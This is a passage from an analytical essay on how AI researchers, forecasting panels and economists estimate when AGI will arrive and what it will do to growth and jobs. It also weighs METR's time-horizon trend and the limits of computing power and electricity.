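Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who fears a war or a global ban on AI should therefore give full automation of labor a lower probability than HLMI. But this can't explain much of the gap, because lowering the probability from 50% to 10% this way would require researchers to expect, with about 80% probability, a major disruption to science within decades.

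The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before asking about full automation of labor, AI Impacts asks about particular occupations, including truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Someone who has just thought about automating surgery may go on to consider other physical jobs, such as nursing or electrical work, and give a date for the hardest job they can think of. Someone who reads "every task" without first being asked about occupations may think of tasks like those in AI benchmarks. If so, the HLMI dates are closer to what researchers believe about cognitive work, and the later dates are closer to what they believe about all work. Nobody has tested this, and even if it is true, either set of answers could still be wrong.

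The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The dates for full automation of labor moved less steadily than those for HLMI, getting about 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 66 years earlier by 2024. The 2023 answers are so spread out that the averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski found two big clusters of researchers, one giving probabilities near zero for the end of this century and the other near 100%.

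Readers mostly hear about the earlier dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for HLMI, and the seventh also gave the date for full automation of labor.

He proposes to fix this by pooling the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling prevents people from picking whichever date they like, but the resulting date matches few people's views, because it is a compromise between two groups who may have been thinking about different things. Anyone who quotes 2042 from the latest round should also quote 2098 and say that the researchers' answers are inconsistent.

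### Who answers the surveys

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey did not respond. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the forecast dates are wrong by an unknown amount. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate, one reader suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not bothered to open the survey.

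Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies to such objections in its *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so only a few people quit once they saw the topic. Researchers who had thought very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% risk of human extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else.

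That is good evidence about the risk answers, but it doesn't directly show that the dates are sound. One check suggests the dates are slightly too late, because people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier.

The response rate has also halved since 2016. If the researchers who still reply are the ones most excited about AI, that alone would make the forecast date earlier. But it can't explain the large shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the response rate only fell from 17% to 15%.

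Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had more than 4,000 respondents, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%. Its questions were mostly about attitudes to AI, so it is little help in estimating when AGI might arrive.

The missing staff of the leading AI companies are a different problem. They are a small part of the field, so adding them would not change the result much. Suppose AI Impacts had found another 158 of them for the latest round, a tenth of the sample, and that on average they gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042. The overall average for 2042 would rise from 50% to about 54%, which would bring the date forward by perhaps two years. Their absence matters more to readers who think these employees know things that other researchers don't. A survey of the whole field is the wrong tool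 for those readers, because it gives a first-year graduate student's opinion as much weight as that of someone who trains the largest models.

The 2024 answers' more serious weakness is their age. In December 2024 the reasoning models that now dominate had only just appeared, and AI had not yet proved any famous conjecture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts underestimated progress over the following 18 months. A new round would probably give earlier dates, though the 2019 survey is a reason not to be sure.

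### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because LEAP is a standing panel, it is better than a fresh sample for tracking changes in opinion.

In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The panel expected faster progress than it had expected in 2025.

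Like the panel's 25% chance by 2039, the 2050 date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that only 80% likely, so the probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (This is rough, because it multiplies the median answers to two questions.)

LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. But the LEAP panel's date is eight years later than the AI Impacts date, even though the panel answered well over a year after the AI Impacts respondents. This may be partly because LEAP's definition is strict in other ways, such as its 90th-percentile standard and its limit on cost. The panel also includes many people who are not AI researchers, and the institute reports the median person's date instead of averaging everyone's curves.

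An earlier LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched actual progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, at first mistakenly presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

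The share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% even though her own probability of rapid progress is zero. Another panelist would also answer 23% if he thought there was a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these views a panelist holds.

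A critic pointed this out in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, and the blogger titotal explained it at greater length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Quoting the result as "a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" repeats the mistake.

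The AGI question also depends on a vote by the panel, but it doesn't have the same problem. Either most panelists will agree that AGI exists or they won't, so a percentage given as an answer is a probability.

### Whether current methods are enough

Researchers also disagree about whether today's methods can lead to AGI at all. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

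The 76% is not evidence that AGI is far away, though people often cite it that way. The respondents were not giving a date, and a researcher can think both that AGI needs a new idea and that someone will have the idea in 2028. It is also hard to say what counted as a current approach, because the field's main training method changes every year or two.

The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 shows that some researchers do combine these opinions. All 103 respondents had contributed to AI papers, some of which were only preprints. The poll's definition of AGI was fairly undemanding: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person.

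According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. But 52.4% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were only 103 respondents and we can't know how well they represent the field. But about 68 of them thought AGI existed or was at most five years off, and about 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some of them may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough. The rest expect the breakthrough within five years.

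## How economists' views have changed

Economists have changed their views less than AI researchers have. Most economists surveyed now expect AI to become much more capable within a few years, but they still expect the economy to grow at about its usual rate.

The most thorough evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before the AI results of autumn 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

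The 69 economists aren't a random sample of the profession. The team invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 (3%) finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, describes the 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the list of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. The others work on AI (24) or on growth and technology (43). The 69 were also younger and less often cited than the invited economists as a group. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and geography, which made little difference to the main results.

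### What they expect from AI and from the economy

The participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone was using AI for it.

In the slow scenario, AI can review scientific literature at the level of a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, while robots can help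 in any home or factory in the world. The rapid scenario is close to AGI, and it requires more than many definitions of AGI do because it includes robots.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Karger and colleagues usually combine the AI company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts". These experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists did. In both groups, a quarter of respondents gave the slow scenario at least 60% and another quarter gave it 17% or less.

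All the groups expected economic growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with 2.4% over the previous five years. That is slightly more optimistic than most professional forecasts. Of nine from government agencies, international bodies and private firms, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% if AI progress is rapid.

The forecasts for 2050 differ more. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The richest tenth of American households held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023.

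| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth a year, overall | Growth a year, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid | Wealth of richest tenth, overall | Wealth of richest tenth, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
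| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists expect large changes in the rapid scenario. The economy of 2050 would be 25% bigger than in their overall forecast, and the richest tenth would own a share of wealth last seen in 1939. Labor force participation would fall by about seven points, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that, or ten million jobs, to AI. But none of these changes would be unprecedented. American growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the median economist expects slower growth than that even if machines become better than people at most things.

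The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread. Even if progress is rapid, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire may also have pulled the answers towards historical values, because it displayed past data prominently next to each question.

The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecast. For 2050, the median economist's 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

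### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

None of these medians is close to the growth rates that people in the AI industry talk about. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more.

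In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, lists fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, to show how far apart they are. The forecasts date from March 2023 to September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points a year. These range from 0.07 points, forecast by Daron Acemoglu in 2024, to 2.8 points, which would take American growth to nearly 5%.

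The twelve forecasts are not fully independent. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reran it with different numbers. The forecasters at the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same estimate as Acemoglu, that 23% of the tasks AI can affect are worth automating. If that estimate is too low, several of the forecasts are too low as well. Some of the forecasts are for productivity and others are for output.

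The remaining two forecasts are 18 points, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, by the research group Epoch AI. In both, machines take over most or all tasks within about two decades, whereas most of the twelve lower forecasts are about what generative AI could do to existing jobs. Neither high figure is a plain prediction. Korinek and Suh were describing a scenario, and Ege Erdil, who led Epoch's work, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

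Cunningham concluded from comparisons like these that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and AI company staff would make similar forecasts if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on their own data. If you repeatedly pick one of the economists at random, and then pick an outcome at random from the range that economist thinks possible, the outcomes will vary for three reasons. The economists disagree about AI, so they give different probabilities to rapid progress. They disagree about economics, so they expect different growth from the same amount of progress. And each of them is unsure what will happen.

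For growth up to 2030, individual uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variation, disagreement about economics for 16.1%, and disagreement about AI for 0.3%. The pattern is the same for the other outcomes. For labor force participation in 2050, for example, disagreement about economics accounts for 39.7% and disagreement about AI for 0.2%.

The raw answers show why the difference is so big. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario at least a 20% chance, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. The median forecasts imply growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and about 2.3% without, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

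Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this test, so disagreement among economists about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%. Even a 43-point disagreement about which is more likely changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

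The bigger problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines superintelligence, and their different growth forecasts would look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. Respondents who departed from the scenario in their written explanations mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

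Both conclusions can be right, because they are about different people. Cunningham compared forecasts that assume something like AGI with forecasts that don't. Karger and colleagues compared economists with one another, few of whom expected explosive growth in any scenario. But the AI experts in the survey support Karger's conclusion. Although they gave nearly the same probability of moderate or rapid progress as the economists, they expected 5.3% growth in 2050 if progress is rapid, while the economists expected 3.5%.

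### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement on AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek and Cunningham organized it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

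Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, and former officials such as Jason Furman. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, Ben Bernanke and Joseph Stiglitz also signed. So did Acemoglu, who won the economics Nobel in 2024 and was long the best-known skeptic of large economic effects from AI.

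The four-sentence statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signers add that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and could bring large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand the economics and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

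The statement's first three sentences use "may" and "could", so people who put the chance of radically more powerful AI by 2036 at 10% and people who put it at 90% could both honestly sign them. The statement contains no probability, growth forecast or specific policy, and it does not mention AGI. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, adds that the statement reflects its signers' individual views and is one contribution to an unsettled debate.

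The final sentence also commits signers to believing that the chance is high enough to justify preparing now, and that governments and companies should try to influence the technology's direction. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to this. He didn't deny that AI might have big effects, but he thought it absurd for policymakers to start steering it "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said that such steering had destroyed nuclear power, for example.

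Given Cochrane's objection, a missing signature isn't evidence that an economist dismisses AGI. Signing isn't evidence of expecting AGI either, because, as Axios observes, the organizers got such broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague.

The typical economist in Karger's survey could probably have signed the statement, but with less conviction than its wording suggests. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and within it the median economist gave a 10% chance to growth of 7% or more by 2050, which together imply a chance of about 1.4%. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because AI could also advance rapidly after 2030, but most of these economists saw growth on that scale as a remote possibility.

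### Economists who changed their minds

Acemoglu's forecast has stayed consistent, though his signature might suggest he changed his mind. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by at most 0.71% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. In May 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that his view hadn't changed much, Digital Today reported. A month later his estimate was about 0.55%, with 5% of tasks profitable to automate (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

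In July, the month he signed, Acemoglu repeated the forecast in an essay. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years.

Acemoglu signed for a different reason. He wanted to stop AI companies from pursuing AGI, which doesn't require thinking that they will reach it soon. He wrote on X that the industry's focus on AGI was "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that redirecting it should be the first priority.

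Daron Acemoglu seems to have changed his mind about what AI can do, or at least about how to discuss it. In an August interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he said that anyone who still thought AI was a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together without understanding, must have their "head in the sand". He praised AI's mathematical proofs but said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside programming.

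In October Acemoglu went further, calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in posts collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, though he suspected that the labs were building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". According to Tatar-inform's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*, he told the German magazine Spiegel that coming even close to superintelligence would end the labor market, and that this threat could arise within ten years.

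These statements are compatible if the 5% is Acemoglu's central forecast and he thinks superintelligence is an unlikely but serious danger. In June he told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. So in Acemoglu's case, Cunningham is right that the main disagreement is about the AI, and Acemoglu should raise his forecast a great deal if he comes to think AGI is close.

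Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, was "definitely on the more skeptical side" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned through a problem step by step before answering, which made it more reliable and able to handle many more kinds of problem. Imas then began to think that AI was "potentially an industrial revolution-scale event, if not more", according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from April. He still thinks the damage to jobs depends on how fast the change happens, since a slow change would give people time to find new roles.

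Cunningham's change of view had less to do with any new model. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can do. Once he did ask, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. He says this view was already common and he had read, or at least skimmed, many arguments for it. His account is unusually candid evidence that economists could work on AI full time without seriously considering the most important premise.

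Korinek took AI seriously much earlier. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) writes that Korinek moved from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015, when he sensed how much the technology might change. That was seven years before ChatGPT, so he can't have been responding to the evidence that persuaded Imas. He now leads research at Anthropic, which gives him a stake in the question, but he held his views for about a decade before taking the job.

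An Oxford academic remains skeptical in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026), calling forecasts of 10% to 15% growth "an illusion, if not a delusion". The main argument is that manufacturing, law, banking and similar professions make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so if AI doubled productivity there, total output would rise by only 20%. Most of the rest is work such as care, construction and hospitality, where the writer expects AI to have little effect.

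The sum is correct, but it doesn't support such a dismissive conclusion. An extra 20% of output over ten years is about 1.8% a year, which would nearly double the current growth rate. The writer also says their own research group considers up to half of British and American jobs vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with AI mattering in only a fifth of the economy. Most importantly, the argument assumes that AI won't affect the other 80%, so it doesn't refute people who expect AGI with capable robots.

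### Whether few economists take AGI seriously

At least a dozen economists take AGI seriously, though people who expect it soon often complain that economists ignore it, and some put the number lower. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of academic economists in the United States, published a volume on the subject, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). The acknowledgments of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, list 22 people who commented on its model, most of them established economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer.

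Few economists used to model radical automation, but Korinek and colleagues' paper, the source of the Anthropic scenarios for 2030, includes it as one end of a range that policymakers can plan for. At the modest end, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. At the extreme end, AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios show what different assumptions imply, so the 15% figure isn't a forecast.

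Karger's survey is also evidence against the complaint, but weaker than it seems. Sixty-nine economists spent hours thinking about AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and on average they gave it a one in seven chance of arriving by 2030. But the response rate was so low that the survey can't show what share of the profession would spend that time, since economists who find AGI silly had little reason to accept the invitation.

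A better version of the complaint is that economists consider AGI without letting it change their expectations. Korinek told the New York Times that many of his peers shy away from extreme scenarios, an impulse he finds "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". The median economist's forecast of 3.3% growth if AI progress is rapid fits this description. It is less than a quarter of the growth in Korinek's extreme scenario, even though the AI in the survey's scenario is at least as capable.

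But much of that gap could come from different expectations about adoption. In Korinek's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while the median economist in the survey expected it to assist with only about a quarter of working hours by then, even if progress is rapid. Economists who expect slow adoption can take AGI seriously and still predict ordinary growth for 2030. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the surveyed economists' forecast of 3.5% growth for 2050, because firms would have had twenty years to adopt AGI by then.

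Furman's experience suggests that the topic still makes economists uncomfortable. He ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff. In October 2026 he said that if he were running it again he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over 20 staff members with PhDs or on their way to one. He went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), writing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. He reports that the reaction was mostly negative, including from friends and former colleagues. He makes no claim about AGI and insists only that his view is "not so obviously wrong".

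Most economists' central forecast has hardly moved. A month before the statement appeared, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Opinions about AI itself are changing faster. When the LEAP panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than respondents to Karger's survey had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

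## The argument that measured progress leads to AGI soon

The argument that has done most to change opinion since 2024 is based on a trend, not on any one system. It has four premises: measured AI ability has risen steadily for years, the measurements track useful ability, the rise will continue for some years, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. People who reject the conclusion usually deny one or two of these premises, and how much doubt they can justify depends on which ones they deny.

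### Measured ability has risen steadily

Most benchmarks can't show a long trend because AI systems soon get nearly every question right, and scores on the harder test that replaces the old one aren't comparable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed experts on them. The easiest set, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, consists of 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. The problems in the hardest set occupy an expert for a full working day. METR gave the tasks to 13 models released from 2019 onwards and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

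p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-2, from 2019, failed at every task that took people more than a minute. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. By February 2026 the longest horizon was 12 hours. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls that close to the most METR can measure, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check.

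The estimates for recent models are rough. METR's late-2025 figure for Claude Opus 4.5 depended on 14 long tasks, and its upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026. It also removed some flawed tasks, and the revised trend was steeper than the old one. Another objection was that the neat relation between a task's length and an AI's success came entirely from tasks of under a minute, but when a reader reran the analysis without those tasks, the slope hardly changed.

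Twelve hours has to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, a working month. If the trend continues, that will take 13 months at one doubling every three and a half months, or 27 months at the older rate of one every seven months.

| 50% time horizon | Doublings needed from February 2026 | Reached at the faster rate | Reached at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
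| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | 2029 | 2032 |

In March 2025, METR projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. If the length of tasks AI can complete had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been a little over three hours by February 2026, about a quarter of the measured length.

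Every date in the table falls before 2035, which is why the trend persuades people who disagree about what AGI requires. But nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used METR's measurements to predict when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. They consider the lack of an agreed horizon for that point a huge weakness of the method, and they aren't sure that any finite horizon marks it. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study didn't show AGI was five years away and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, so the second claim now looks weaker, but the first still holds.

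In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked whether the faster trend was limited to METR's tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data from four measures of ability, then compared the predictions with later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times steeper than the line for older models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

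Mathematics provides evidence of progress that doesn't depend on timing people at tasks. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved its last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* AI also helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Answers leaked into training data can raise a model's benchmark score, but they can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it before.

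### Whether the measurements track useful ability

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care METR had taken over its programming tasks but thought it was a mistake to measure their difficulty by how long they take an expert. METR rated each model by the length of the tasks it gets right half the time. Marcus is right that a task's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for models. Models have stumbled over counting the letters in a word, for example, which takes a person a second. On average, though, models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. This pattern is enough to draw a trend, but not to predict whether AI can do a particular job.

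A more serious objection is that METR's tasks come with exact instructions and an automatic test of success, and few jobs have both. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that agents often wrote code that passed every test, but that their work very rarely passed a manual review.

In early 2025, METR had open-source developers work on their own tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, so a respectable benchmark score didn't guarantee usefulness.

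When METR repeated the experiment later that year, it found that AI, which had slowed developers down the first time, now sped them up by between 4% and 20%. METR had good reason to think this estimate was too low, because developers were holding back the tasks on which AI would help most. They dreaded doing those tasks by hand. One told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it.

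Most of the evidence is about software, and progress there may not carry over to other work, such as law. METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, which improved at roughly the same rate as the original seven-month doubling. However, a skill that starts far behind can double for years before anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI also warns that the measures it found speeding up are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, so they can expect the fastest progress in those fields.

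The horizon also depends heavily on the reliability required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two numbers give a value of about 0.58 for b, the slope in METR's formula, which makes the curve very flat. On that curve, the model would still fail about one in fifteen of the tasks that take a person three minutes.

If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, models reach 80% reliability on a task 3.4 doublings after they reach 50%, a delay of one to two years. For 99% reliability the delay is three to seven years, though this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Accepting the reliability objection therefore delays the dates in the table by years, and past 2035 for the longest tasks at the slower rate.

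An AI's reliability matters less when its work is easier to check. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours to draft and two hours to check. With an AI that gets half of its drafts right, the lawyer spends two hours checking and, half the time, ten hours redoing the work, an average of seven hours. With an AI that gets a quarter right, the average is nine and a half hours, only half an hour less than drafting without the AI. But a mathematician with a program that checks proofs automatically can use a much less reliable system. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct proof.

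The impressive mathematical results are therefore less relevant to law or management than they seem. They show conclusively that AI can do more than repeat what it has read, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will soon do work whose quality only an expert can judge, and only slowly.

### Whether the rise can continue

A rule of thumb from the astronomer J. Richard Gott gives a rough estimate of how long a trend will last. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T / (T + t). METR's trend goes back about seven years, so it has a 70% chance of lasting three more and a 44% chance of lasting nine more, to the end of 2035. The faster trend is only about three years old, so it has a 50% chance of lasting another three. The rule doesn't account for what drives the trend, so the likely obstacles need to be considered separately.

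Part of the recent speed-up may come from a change companies can make only once. When they started to train reasoning models, they used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then raised that share quickly. Going from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much computing power without any new chips, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected progress to return to its earlier, slower rate in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. That hadn't happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

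The supply of computing power is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023.

Electricity looks like the tightest limit towards 2030. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected about 1,000 by 2030, with AI responsible for three quarters of the increase. If AI facilities used a fifth of the 2025 total, their consumption would grow about fivefold. But computing power growing 2.5 times a year would increase almost a hundredfold over the same five years. To run on the projected electricity, chips would have to do about 20 times as much work per unit of electricity by 2030, and they have never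 improved that quickly. So either companies will find much more power than the agency expects or the growth in computing will slow.

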